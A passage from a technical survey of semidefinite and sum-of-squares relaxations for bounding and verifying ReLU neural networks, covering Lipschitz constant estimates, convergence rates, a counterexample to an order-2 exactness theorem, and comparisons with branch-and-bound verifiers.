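| Global (radius 10) | 14.56 (12,246 s) | 17.85 (2,869 s) | 9.69 |
| Local (radius 0.1) | 12.70 (20,596 s) | 16.07 (4,217 s) | 8.20 |

HR-2 closed about 40% of the distance between the Shor bound and the lower bound, and took four to five times as long. The true constant could be anywhere between 9.69 and 14.56, since random sampling in 784 dimensions can easily miss the worst input. The paper attributes the near tie on the random networks to their small size. But the larger network also had trained weights, so the difference could be due to size or training.

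To test whether tighter constants are useful, the paper turned them into robustness certificates. For the digit classifier, it computed one constant for each of the 45 pairs of classes, on a region large enough to contain every image and every allowed change to it. These constants certified 98.8% of the 10,000 MNIST test images for pixel changes of up to 0.01, 90.2% for changes of up to 0.05 and 67.6% for changes of up to 0.1. The improvement at 0.1 was small, since an earlier bound on the gradient had certified 65%.

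The main benefit is that the work doesn't grow with the number of images. If each of the 45 constants takes as long to compute as those in the table, all 45 take 6 to 11 days. At the 25 minutes per image that Raghunathan and colleagues reported for their direct first-order SDP, 10,000 images would take about 174 days. However, a global constant is cruder because it applies the worst slope anywhere in the region to every image.

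A second test used a classifier trained to separate random points near two spheres in 80 dimensions. Using one constant for the whole region, HR-2 and LipOpt-3 certified the following shares of a million random points:

| Allowed change | HR-2 | LipOpt-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.5% | 69.0% |
| 0.03 | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 37.2% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 0% |

### More hidden layers

Each additional hidden layer adds one more factor to the gradient. With two hidden layers, the objective is

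$$t^\top W_1^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(s^1)\, W_2^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(s^2)\, a,$$

which contains products $t_i s^1_j s^2_k$ of degree 3. With $\ell$ hidden layers, its degree is $\ell + 1$. Order $d$ only covers degrees up to $2d$, so the order must be at least $(\ell+1)/2$, rounded up. Two hidden layers already need order 2 just to write down the objective. This differs from the verification problem in the earlier sections, whose polynomials have degree 2 at every depth because each layer's outputs are variables.

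Introducing a new variable for each product $s^1_js^2_k$ lowers the degree, but two layers of 100 neurons would then add 10,000 variables to the large matrix, which is too many. For each cubic term in the objective, the paper instead adds a matrix whose 3 rows correspond to the monomials $1$, $t_i$ and $s^1_js^2_k$. A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons needs 16,000 of these matrices. The version called HR-1 adds them to the first-order relaxation and leaves out the second-order matrices for pairs.

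On one random network of this shape, in the densest setting, HR-1 gave an upper bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds and LipOpt-3 gave 3.57 in 6 seconds, while the sampled lower bound was 0.62. At half that density, LipOpt-4 gave 0.85 but took almost eight hours, while HR-1 gave 1.16 in under three minutes. With two hidden layers, the bounds that were quick to compute were at least twice the sampled lower bounds.

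Reviewers at NeurIPS, which published the paper, doubted that the method would work for deeper networks. One praised the exact encoding of the slope but suspected that the relaxation loses more information with each layer. This reviewer later lowered the score from 8 to 7 because other reviewers had questioned the method's practicality. Another objected that the draft contained no certification experiments, concluded that the work "shows no practical relevance", and lowered the score from 4 to 3.

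In their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, the authors agreed about scale. They estimated that a network like AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, would require about $10^{33}$ variables, and still about $10^7$ if bounded one layer at a time. They argued that no competing method could handle networks that large while guaranteeing both valid bounds and convergence in the limit, and they hoped to make progress by exploiting the structure of convolutional layers. They also promised certification experiments, which the final version includes.

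### Choosing larger groups: the sublevel hierarchy

HR-2 uses only pairs, and the two-neuron example shows that larger groups can give better bounds. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization*, gave a general method for choosing the groups. For each constraint, the user picks a level, which is the number of variables in each group, and a depth, which is the number of groups. The relaxation contains all the first-order conditions, and for each group it adds a second-order moment matrix and a second-order localizing matrix for the constraint. In terms of sums of squares, each constraint gets extra quadratic multipliers, each containing only the variables of one group.

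Level 0 is the Shor relaxation. If one group contains all the variables, the result is the full second order. HR-2 is the special case that uses level 2 for the constraints that fit into a pair of variables and level 0 for the affine equations. Earlier methods for power grids and max-cut problems, which apply the second order only to cliques below a certain size, are also special cases. The same construction works between any two consecutive orders, and within the cliques of a sparse problem.

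The second-order matrix for a group has 15 rows at level 4, 28 at level 6 and 45 at level 8, compared with 5,151 for the full second order with 100 variables. Choosing the groups is difficult because 100 variables contain about 186 billion groups of eight. Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best ones. They consider only runs of consecutive variables and compare several rules for choosing among them. One rule selects groups whose entries in the first-order solution are large, and others use how often a group occurs in the problem's cliques. On two max-cut problems, random selection gave the best bound in four of eight settings, more often than any other rule. For their main experiments, they used the simplest rule, which takes the runs in order.

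The test networks had random weights, one hidden layer and as many inputs as hidden neurons. One set of problems bounds the Lipschitz constant, and the other bounds the network's output directly, as in verification. Each constraint had a single group. The "best known" value in the table is either the true maximum or a lower bound on it. The last column gives the time for the Shor relaxation and for level 8.

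| Problem | Hidden neurons | Best known | Shor | Level 8 | Gap closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, radius 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 100% | 0.1 s, 26 s |
| Lipschitz, radius 10 | 40 | 7.40 | 9.07 | 8.78 | 17% | 33 s, 334 s |
| Lipschitz, radius 0.1 | 40 | 5.02 | 7.30 | 7.07 | 10% | 144 s, 254 s |
| Output, radius 10 | 5 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 88% | 0.01 s, 2 s |
| Output, radius 10 | 50 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 69.92 | 8% | 82 s, 333 s |
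| Output, radius 0.1 | 50 | 0.614 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 2% | 106 s, 206 s |

The improvement is large for tiny networks and shrinks as they grow. With 50 neurons and a radius of 10, the level-8 bound is still more than two and a half times the best known value. The output problems also give little evidence about whether the method could change a verification result. At radius 0.1, the best known value was positive in nine of the ten networks, so no method could have proven the output negative. In the tenth, the Shor bound was already negative.

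One reason for the small gains may be that the groups are too small to contain all the variables in a neuron's conditions. In the output problems, a level-8 group consists of seven network inputs and one neuron, but the neuron's input $v_j$ depends on all 50 network inputs. For example, multiplying the condition $x_j \ge v_j$ by $u_1^2$ produces the monomial $u_1^2u_{30}$, which no second-order matrix contains if $u_1$ and $u_{30}$ are never in the same group. The solver can choose the values of such moments almost freely, so the extra conditions on the neuron restrict very little. HR-2 avoids this by making $v_j$ a variable, but the pair $\{s_j, v_j\}$ is then no longer linked to the limits on the network inputs.

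The method performed much better on sparse problems with few variables per constraint. On a max-cut problem with 800 nodes and few edges, level 8 closed 99% of the gap between the Shor bound and the best known cut. On max-cut problems with 100 nodes and at least half of all possible edges, it closed only 17% to 20%. Increasing the depth can also help. On relaxations for finding large cliques in graphs, Chen and colleagues used up to 60 pairs per constraint and closed 52% to 82% of the gap to the best value found by random sampling. They did not report a similar test on neural networks with many groups per constraint. They consider it a big challenge to adapt the method to large trained networks with convolutional or max-pooling layers.

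## How fast do the bounds converge?

Putinar's theorem guarantees that the bounds approach the true maximum $\gamma^*$ as the order $d$ grows, but it doesn't determine how quickly. The error at order $d$ is the order-$d$ bound minus $\gamma^*$. It would help to know how fast the error shrinks in the worst case, whether it reaches zero at some finite order, and which networks have zero error at order 2, since few networks are small enough for order 3.

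### Worst-case rates

The oldest general result, by Nie and Schweighofer (2007), assumes only the Archimedean condition, which every ReLU network with a box of inputs satisfies. It bounds the error by a constant times $(\log d)^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 0$ depends on the constraints. This rate is so slow that even with $\alpha = 1$, halving the bound requires squaring the order $d$. *The Effective Lasserre's Perturbative Positivstellensatz* (2026) credits Baldi and Mourrain (2023) with the first big improvement, which replaced the logarithm with a power of $d$.

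The bounds' convergence rate depends on the Łojasiewicz exponent Ł of the constraints, which measures how far a point can be from the feasible set $K$ if it violates the constraints only slightly. Ł is the smallest number of at least 1 such that every point near $K$ with largest violation $\eta$ is within a constant times $\eta^{1/Ł}$ of $K$.

*Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga, 2026) points out that the exponent Ł is 1 under common regularity assumptions. For a ReLU network it is at most 2, and exactly 2 if some neuron's input can be exactly 0. To prove the upper bound, suppose that a pair $(v, x)$ violates each ReLU condition by at most $\eta \le 1$. Let $m = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, which is the smaller of $x$ and $x - v$, so $m \ge -\eta$. If $m$ is positive, then $m^2 \le x(x-v) \le \eta$. So $x$ is within $\sqrt\eta$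 of the correct output. Each layer magnifies earlier errors by at most a fixed factor, so the whole point is within a constant times $\sqrt\eta$ of $K$, and Ł is at most 2. If a neuron's input can be exactly 0, Ł can't be smaller, because the pair $v = 0$, $x = \sqrt\eta$ violates only the equation $x(x-v) = 0$, by $\eta$, while $x$ is $\sqrt\eta$ from the correct output.

The table lists the successive guarantees for a problem with $n$ variables. The last column gives the factor by which the order must grow to halve the guaranteed error for the earlier network with 2 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons, which has $n = 66$ and Ł $= 2$.

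| Result | Error is at most a constant times | Factor for half the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and Schweighofer (2007) | $(\log d)^{-\alpha}$ | no fixed factor |
| Baldi and Mourrain (2023) | $d^{-2/(5nŁ)}$ | about $10^{99}$ |
| Baldi, Mourrain and Parusiński (2025) | $d^{-1/(7Ł+3)}$ | 131,072 |
| Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues (May 2026) | $d^{-1/(2Ł)}$ | 16 |
| Two groups (October 2026) | $(\log d)^4/d^2$ | about 1.4 for large $d$ |

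Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues obtained their rate by adding one new variable for each constraint. This turns the problem into one over a box, where better rates were already known. Replacing each new variable in the box certificate with its constraint gives a certificate for the original problem.

The last row can't be improved in general. Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations*, proved that the rate $(\log d)^4/d^2$ holds for every Archimedean set of constraints, whatever its Łojasiewicz exponent, and that some problems converge no faster. They used generative AI extensively to produce these results, and so far they have published only formal proofs, which the program Lean can check. Zhao and Gan (2026), in *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin*, give the same rate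 with a written proof.

Zhao and Gan build an identity whose multipliers are infinite power series. Cutting off the series at degree $L$ leaves an error that shrinks like $2^{-L}$, and a second identity, which follows from the Archimedean condition, absorbs this error. The degree therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the multipliers' size. The constant in their formula depends on the constraints but holds for all objectives of bounded degree and size, so for a fixed network and input box, the same constant works for every pair of classes. According to the formula, the degree guaranteed to suffice rises about 35-fold when the tolerated error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

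The worst case of Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues shows how much the way of writing the constraints matters. They minimize $x_3$ over the unit ball subject to

$$x_1 \ge 0,\qquad x_2 \ge 0,\qquad x_1x_2x_3 + x_3^5 \ge 0.$$

Given the first two inequalities, the third holds exactly when $x_3 \ge 0$, so the minimum is 0. In this form the error is at least a constant times $(\log d)^4/d^2$. Replacing the third constraint with $x_3 \ge 0$ makes the order-1 bound exact, because the constraints then directly require the objective to be nonnegative.

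Allowing products of constraints, as in Schmüdgen's theorem, improves the optimal rate only to $(\log d)^2/d^2$. A faster rate of $1/d^4$ holds if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent at every feasible point.

### Boxes and sparse relaxations

Specific sets often have better rates than the general theorems imply. For the box $[-1,1]^n$, with the constraints $1 - x_i^2 \ge 0$, Laurent and Slot proved a rate of $1/d^2$ for certificates with products, and Baldi and Slot proved $1/d$ for Putinar's certificates. *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies* (2024) surveys the results up to that point. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues have since shown that the best possible rate is $1/d^4$ for both types of certificate. The polynomial $(1 - x_1^2)(1 - x_2^2)$, a product of two constraints, is a worst case for Putinar's certificates.

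These theorems don't apply directly to a network, because its ReLU equations restrict the feasible points to a thin subset of the box. They are mainly useful here in the proofs for general constraints.

Korda, Magron and Ríos-Zertuche (2025) studied the clique-based relaxations, which are the ones that people can solve for networks of any depth. They assume that the cliques satisfy the running intersection property and that each clique's own constraints are Archimedean. If every clique has Łojasiewicz exponent 1, the error is at most a constant times

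$$d^{-18/(55\omega + 238)},$$

where $\omega$ is the number of variables in the largest clique. The total number of variables doesn't appear in the exponent, so the rate doesn't deteriorate as the network gets deeper.

The exponent is still tiny, about 0.016 for cliques of 16 variables, as in the network with layers of eight. The order would therefore have to grow by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{18}$ to halve the guaranteed error. With certificates that contain products, the exponent for sparse problems on a box is $2/(\omega+3)$, which reduces this factor to about 700. The cliques of a ReLU network have Łojasiewicz exponent 2, so even the first formula doesn't cover them as it stands. The October 2026 theorems are about dense relaxations, and it isn't clear how far their rates apply to sparse ones.

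### What the rates promise at low orders

Each of these theorems bounds the error by $C$ times some function of $d$ once $d$ exceeds some threshold $d_0$, and none gives a guarantee at order 2 or 3. The October results don't specify $C$ or $d_0$.

Even the shape of the best general rate, $(\log d)^4/d^2$, is uninformative at low orders, because it rises until $d$ is about 7 and doesn't fall back below its value at $d = 2$ until about $d = 80$. The theorem that gives the $1/d^4$ rate doesn't imply that the error falls 16-fold from order 1 to order 2, even though $1/d^4$ does.

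The error is known at every order in a few examples. One is the problem on which Kočvara tested interior-point solvers, which minimizes $1 - x^2$ subject to $(1-x^2)^3 \ge 0$. Henrion (2026) showed that its error is exactly

$$\frac{1}{d(d-2)} \quad \text{for } d \ge 3,$$

which is $\tfrac13$ at order 3 and $\tfrac1{99}$ at order 11. With the constraint written as $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, order 1 is exact.

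For neural networks, the convergence rates are useful mainly for ruling out very slow convergence in the limit. Deciding whether the order-2 relaxation is worth solving requires experiments or theorems about exactness.

### The gradient test

Nie proved in 2014 that some finite order of the hierarchy gives the exact maximum if the constraints are Archimedean and three conditions hold at every point where the objective reaches its maximum. The gradients of the active constraints (the equations, and the inequalities that hold with equality) must be linearly independent. Every active inequality must have a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier, which roughly means that loosening it would raise the maximum. The objective must curve downward in every direction along the surface where the active constraints hold with equality.

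The usual description of a ReLU does not satisfy the gradient condition. The gradient of $x(x - v)$ with respect to $(v, x)$ is $(-x,\; 2x - v)$.

- If the neuron is on, then $x = v > 0$ and the gradient is $(-v, v)$. This is a multiple of $(-1, 1)$, the gradient of the active inequality $x - v \ge 0$.
- If the neuron is off, then $x = 0$ and $v < 0$, and the gradient is $(0, -v)$. This is a multiple of $(0, 1)$, the gradient of the active inequality $x \ge 0$.
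- At the kink, where $v = x = 0$, the gradient is zero.

The condition therefore fails at every feasible point of any network that contains a ReLU in this form, so neither Nie's theorem nor the $1/d^4$ rate applies.

Away from the kink, the gradients are dependent only because a constraint is redundant. If $v$ is positive and $x$ is near $v$, the equation $x(x-v) = 0$ already forces $x = v$, so the inequality $x - v \ge 0$ adds nothing. The kink is a more serious obstacle. Wherever the gradients are independent, the feasible set looks like a smoothly deformed flat piece, possibly with edges and corners. The graph of the ReLU is a line with a bend in it, so no polynomial description in $v$ and $x$ alone can have independent gradients at the bend.

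Failing the test removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that convergence is slow. The two identical neurons from the earlier example fail it everywhere, yet the order-2 bound is exact for them.

### One neuron that no finite order solves

Sometimes, though, the guarantee fails for a real reason. Take two inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ between $-1$ and $1$, one undecided neuron $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ with $v = u_2 + \tfrac12u_1$, and the objective

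$$x - \tfrac12u_1 - \tfrac14u_2.$$

The linear terms could come from neurons that are always on. If the undecided neuron is on, the objective equals $\tfrac34u_2$, which is at most $\tfrac34$. If it is off, the objective is $-\tfrac12u_1 - \tfrac14u_2$, which is also at most $\tfrac34$. So the maximum is $0.75$.

The order-2 bound is at least $0.75125$. To see this, consider a distribution on five points:

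| Weight | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $v$ | $x$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | $-2.25$ | $1$ | $-0.125$ | $0$ | $0.875$ |
| 0.191 | $1$ | $1$ | $1.5$ | $1.5$ | $0.75$ |
| 0.780 | $-0.5$ | $1$ | $0.75$ | $0.75$ | $0.75$ |
| 0.003 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ | $-1.25$ | $0$ | $0.5$ |
| 0.001 | $1$ | $-0.5$ | $0$ | $0$ | $-0.375$ |

Every point satisfies the ReLU conditions exactly, and only the first point violates an input limit, $u_1 \ge -1$. With the limits written as linear inequalities, order 2 requires $\mathbb{E}[(1+u_1)\,\ell^2] \ge 0$ for every polynomial $\ell$ of degree at most 1. The value of any such $\ell$ at the first point is a fixed combination of its values at the other four, with coefficients $-\tfrac{31}{30}$, $\tfrac{31}{15}$, $\tfrac1{10}$ and $-\tfrac2{15}$ in the order of the table. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first point's negative contribution to the expectation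 is at most 92% of the positive contribution of the rest. So the distribution satisfies every order-2 condition, and its average objective is $0.75125$.

Raising the order shrinks this error but never removes it. At any fixed order, we can move the first point toward $u_1 = -2$, $u_2 = 1$, where $v = 0$. If the neuron input at that point is $-s$, the objective there exceeds $0.75$ by $s$. The extra weight on other points needed to offset the violation is only of order $s^2$, so the error stays positive when $s$ is small enough. The maximum is reached along a whole edge of the box as well as at the corner $(-1,-1)$, so Nie's other conditions fail too.

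An error of $0.00125$ would rarely matter in practice, but the example implies that no finite order that depends only on the number of undecided neurons can guarantee an exact bound for the usual encoding, even if that number is 1.

### Counting undecided neurons

The bounds converge much faster when every variable is 0 or 1. With $n$ such variables, order $n$ is exact for any polynomial objective of degree at most $2n$, and constraints raise the order only slightly. This is because, for each of the $2^n$ points, some product of the factors $s_j$ and $1 - s_j$ equals 1 at that point and 0 at the others. No polynomial in $v$ and $x$ equals 1 on the on branch of a ReLU and 0 on the off branch, since any polynomial that equals 1 on the whole on branch also equals 1 at the kink, where the off branch begins.

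Adding the slope as a variable fixes this. For each undecided neuron, let

$$s_j(s_j - 1) = 0, \qquad \big(s_j - \tfrac12\big)v_j \ge 0, \qquad x_j = s_jv_j.$$

These conditions combine the slope description from the Lipschitz problem with an equation for the output. With $U$ undecided neurons, order $U+1$ is then exact for a network of any depth, if the input limits are linear inequalities. The proof is short:

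1. For each on/off pattern, let $q$ be the product of $s_j$ over the neurons that are on and $1 - s_j$ over those that are off. Since $s_j^2 = s_j$, we have $q^2 = q$, so $\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[q^2] \ge 0$. The $2^U$ polynomials $q$ add up to 1, so the numbers $\mathbb{E}[q]$ act as probabilities of the patterns.
2. Order $U + 1$ leaves room to multiply each constraint by $q^2$. In the resulting averages, one can replace each $s_j$ with its value in the pattern, which makes all the constraints linear.
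3. For each pattern with $\mathbb{E}[q] > 0$, the vector $\mathbb{E}[q\,u]/\mathbb{E}[q]$ is therefore an allowed input that really produces this pattern, and $\mathbb{E}[q\,y]/\mathbb{E}[q]$ is the network's output there. If $\mathbb{E}[q] = 0$, the input limits force $\mathbb{E}[q\,u]$ to be zero too, so the pattern contributes nothing.
4. The objective is thus a weighted average of values that the network attains, so it is at most $\gamma^*$.

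With one undecided neuron, order 2 is enough, so this encoding solves the problem above exactly. The five-point distribution fails the new conditions because the factor $(1-s)^2$ isolates the points where the neuron is off, and the average of $1 + u_1$ over those points is negative.

The slope description also passes the gradient test for a single neuron, because at the kink the gradient of $s(s-1)$ points along $s$ and that of $(s-\tfrac12)v$ points along $v$. In a whole network, the test can still fail if several neurons switch at the same input and their gradients are dependent, as with two identical neurons. For almost all choices of the biases this doesn't happen, and the $1/d^4$ rate applies.

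This is no shortcut in practice. For $U = 25$, the order-26 moment matrix has at least $2^{25}$ rows (about 33.5 million), counting only the products of distinct slopes. Storing it would take 9 million gigabytes, while solving the $2^{25}$ linear programs one at a time needs almost no memory. At order 2, the slopes may still tighten the relaxation, but they add one variable for each undecided neuron.

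### A theorem about order 2

In July 2026, Azuma and colleagues published conditions under which order 2 is supposed to be exact for networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. They eliminate the decided neurons and draw an input-sharing graph, with one node for each undecided neuron and an edge between two neurons if some input has a nonzero weight in both. Their theorem requires this graph to be a matching, meaning no neuron has more than one edge. The problem then splits into separate blocks of one or two undecided neurons, each with its own order-2 certificate.

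Each pair of connected neurons must also satisfy the regular rank-one condition, which has two parts. The two neurons' weights on their shared inputs must be proportional, so that these inputs matter only through a single number $t$, which can be scaled to run from $-1$ to $1$. For every value of $t$, each neuron's private inputs must also be able to turn it both on and off. Finally, the linear terms that the always-on neurons leave in the objective may involve a pair's inputs only through $t$ and the two neurons' private sums.

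The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed $t$, the private inputs of the two neurons vary independently. At each end of the range, $t = -1$ or $t = 1$, a neuron's possible pairs $(v, x)$ span a triangle with corners $(L, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(U, U)$, where $L < 0 < U$ are the limits of $v$ at that $t$. Every possible joint state of the two neurons is a mixture of states at the two ends, in the same proportion for both neurons, so any linear inequality that holds for both neurons together is a sum of inequalities that each involve one neuron and $t$. If each of these has an order-2 certificate, the sum of the certificates is a certificate for the joint inequality.

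The gap is in that last step, where the proof certifies the one-neuron inequalities using a result for boxes from *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025). That result requires a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron has only one input, but the 2026 proof applies it to a neuron with two inputs, $t$ and the private sum, and allows any linear objective. The one-neuron problem with the maximum of $0.75$ has this form, and its order-2 bound isn't exact, so the theorem is too strong as stated.

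The pair case fails too. If we add a second neuron with input $u_3 - \tfrac12u_1$ and output weight zero, and set $u_3 = 1$ at all five points, then all the conditions of the theorem hold, and the same calculation still gives a bound of at least $0.75125$.

A weaker version survives. If an undecided neuron shares no inputs with the others and its block's objective depends on the inputs only through $v$, the problem has effectively one input, and order 2 is exact. To see this, scale the neuron's output and its slack $x - v$ so that each has a maximum of 1, and call them $a$ and $b$. The inequality that needs proof is $a + b \le 1$, and since $ab = 0$,

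$$1 - a - b = (1-a-b)^2 + a(1-a)^2 + a^2(1-a) + b(1-b)^2 + b^2(1-b).$$

Each term on the right is a square, or a square times a constraint once one uses $ab = 0$ again.

Azuma and colleagues also work through an example in which order 2 does succeed. Its four inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and its four neurons have the inputs

$$v_1 = \tfrac12u_1 + u_2, \qquad v_2 = -\tfrac12u_1 + u_3, \qquad v_3 = u_4, \qquad v_4 = u_2 + 2.$$

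The output is $x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + x_4$. The fourth neuron is always on because $v_4$ is at least 1. Neurons 1 and 2 share the input $u_1$, and neuron 3 shares nothing, so the graph is a matching. For a given $u_1$, the best choice is $u_2 = u_3 = 1$ with neuron 3 off, which gives $6 - \tfrac12u_1$. The maximum is therefore $\tfrac{13}2$, at $u = (-1, 1, 1, -1)$. The solver MOSEK found an order-2 certificate of this value for the pair, in which the two sides of the identity differ by at most $1.5\times10^{-8}$ in any coefficient. The maximum for the pair occurs at a single corner, whereas the objective in the counterexample has its maximum along an edge. By continuity, though, order 2 also fails for all objectives close enough to the counterexample's.

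### How close are real networks to these conditions?

The theorem covers a fully connected network with nonzero weights only if at most one neuron is undecided. Any two undecided neurons in such a network share all their inputs. This violates the regularity condition, because neither neuron has an input of its own that could switch it once the shared inputs are fixed. Three undecided neurons also violate the matching condition. With at most one undecided neuron, two linear programs already give the exact answer.

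Convolutional layers come only slightly closer. Suppose that each neuron sees a 3 by 3 patch of a single-channel image. A neuron then shares pixels with up to 24 others. With typical weights, the shared parts are proportional only if the two patches have a single pixel in common, which holds for 4 of the 24. The undecided neurons would therefore have to be spread very thinly over the image. With several channels, neurons that see the same patch share all nine pixels, so at most one of them can be undecided.

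Where the conditions hold, linear programming can also solve the problem exactly. A matching splits the problem into blocks with at most two undecided neurons, so each block has at most four on/off combinations and could be solved with at most four linear programs. The theorem is better understood as a first step toward networks in which undecided neurons interact more. Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases where the graph is a general forest or has cycles, and where the shared inputs matter through more than one number.

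### Why no fixed order works for every network

As noted earlier, no fixed order can be exact for every network unless P = NP. By the same argument, unless P = NP, every fixed order has an error of at least $\tfrac12$ on some of Soltanalian's max-cut networks. The maximum output of these networks is a whole number, so rounding a bound with a smaller error would give the exact maximum.

This is also why the constants in the convergence rates matter. If a single constant $C$ and a single threshold $d_0$ worked for all networks, the rate $(\log d)^4/d^2$ would bring the error below $\tfrac12$ at the same order for every network. Unless P = NP, $C$ or $d_0$ must therefore grow with the network. An order that grows with the number of undecided neurons, such as $U + 1$ in the encoding with slopes, is compatible with this because the size of the corresponding relaxations grows exponentially.

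## How do these bounds compare with other verifiers?

When a first-order bound is too loose to settle whether a property holds, a verifier can use more computation to raise the order, add constraints to the first-order matrix, or divide the problem into cases in which some of the undecided neurons are on or off.

### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound starts by bounding the margin over the whole input box. If the bound isn't negative, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and bounds the margin separately with that neuron on and off. It keeps splitting the cases whose bounds still aren't negative. It stops when every case has a negative bound or when it finds an input with a positive margin, so the method is complete.

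There may be many cases, so each bound has to be quick to compute. Bound propagation replaces every undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, which bounds the margin by a linear function of the input. The maximum of this function over a box is easy to compute. The method takes only matrix multiplications, which run fast on GPUs. α-β-CROWN, the winner of the 2022 competition, combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

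For the two identical neurons $x_1 = x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, the upper line is $x_1 \le \tfrac12(u+1)$, and the lower line is $x_2 \ge \alpha u$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Hence

$$x_1 - x_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \big(\tfrac12 - \alpha\big)u.$$

Choosing $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives a bound of $\tfrac12$, the same as the Shor relaxation. α-β-CROWN finds good slopes using gradients. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases. If the neuron is on, then $x_1 = u$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives a bound of 0. If it is off, then $x_1 = 0$, and $\alpha = 0$ also gives 0. Together, the two cases prove the same bound as the order-2 relaxation, which used a 10-row matrix.

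Each case also comes with a condition on the split neuron's input $v$, such as $v \ge 0$ when the neuron is on. The verifier can add $\beta v$ to the upper bound for any multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ (the β in the name), because this term is never negative when $v \ge 0$, and choose $\beta$ to make the resulting bound as small as possible.

The table compares the number of cases with the size of the order-2 relaxation for a network with 5 inputs and $k$ undecided neurons in one hidden layer.

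| Undecided neurons $k$ | On/off patterns, $2^k$ | Patterns that inputs can produce | Rows at order 2 | Interior-point system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | at most 638 | 136 | 120 MB |
| 25 | 34 million | at most 68,406 | 496 | 17 GB |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | at most 2.4 million | 1,596 | 1.7 TB |

The third column is much smaller than the second because each neuron switches along a flat surface in the input space, and $k$ such surfaces divide a five-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{k}{i}$ pieces. Solving 2.4 million linear programs with five variables takes little compute, but 1.7 TB is more than most machines can handle. The linear programs also give the exact maximum, which order 2 may not.

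With hundreds of inputs, nearly all $2^k$ patterns can occur, but the inputs alone make the order-2 matrix too large. Branch and bound may still succeed, because it can find negative bounds long before it has split every neuron.

Splitting can also be very slow on an easy problem. Take $k$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$, feed each into two identical neurons $x_i$ and $x_i'$, and let the output be the sum of the $k$ differences $x_i - x_i'$. The output is always 0. To prove that it stays below $\tfrac12$, a verifier must split all $k$ pairs in every branch, because each unsplit pair adds $\tfrac12$ to its bound. That makes $2^k$ cases. At order 2, one 10-row matrix for each input and its two neurons is enough, so for $k = 50$, 50 small matrices replace about $10^{15}$ cases. Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of neurons, and a verifier could merge them first, but the example shows how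 one algebraic proof can cover all combinations of independent cases.

DeepSDP's slope constraint solves the same example at order 1, with one extra linear condition per pair of neurons. Adding such constraints is therefore a strong alternative to raising the order.

### Adding products of constraints

The slope constraint is a sum of products of linear inequalities, and other such products can also tighten the bound. For the single neuron $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ between $-5$ and $1$, the first-order bound was $\tfrac98$. Multiplying $x \ge 0$ by $1 - u \ge 0$ and using $xu = x^2$ gives $x - x^2 \ge 0$. So $\mathbb{E}[x]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[x^2] \le \mathbb{E}[x]$, and the bound drops to 1.

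Products also imply the triangle constraint of the LP relaxation. Let $v$ lie between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, and write $a = x/h$ and $b = (x - v)/|l|$. The triangle's upper line is then $a + b \le 1$. The ReLU equation says that $ab = 0$, so

$$1 - a - b = (1 - a - b)^2 + a(1-a) + b(1-b).$$

By the same equation, $a(1-a)$ is a multiple of $x(h - v)$ and $b(1-b)$ is a multiple of $(x - v)(v - l)$. Each is a product of two linear constraints on one neuron.

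These products appear in higher-order certificates. Since $a(1-a) = a(1-a)^2 + a^2(1-a)$, the order-2 relaxation already implies $a(1-a) \ge 0$ wherever it imposes both $a \ge 0$ and $a \le 1$. Products of constraints on different neurons belong to Schmüdgen-type certificates.

According to Boyer and colleagues, Batten and colleagues combined a layer-by-layer SDP with triangle constraints in 2021, and Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio added products of linear constraints to it in 2022. There are too many products to include them all, so a heuristic selects a fraction of them.

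In 2022, Brown and colleagues made the formulation exact without raising the order. They write each neuron as two non-negative numbers, its output $x$ and its slack $s = x - v$, and shift the inputs so that both the inputs and the distances to their upper limits are non-negative. They then require every linear equation to hold both on average and in mean square, and the order-1 matrix to be completely positive instead of just positive semidefinite. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices $zz^\top$ where every $z$ has only non-negative entries.

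This makes the relaxation exact, because the matrix describes a mixture of non-negative vectors. An equation with a mean square error of 0 holds for every vector in the mixture. The product $xs$ is never negative, so if its average is 0, it is 0 for every vector. The bounded input box also rules out vectors whose first entry is 0, so each vector describes a real input and the network's true response to it. The objective is therefore an average of true outputs, which can't exceed $\gamma^*$.

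The problem is still hard, because testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. *(DNN)²* uses a tractable substitute, requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite and to have no negative entries. This is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with up to four rows, but not for larger ones.

### One SDP for all classes

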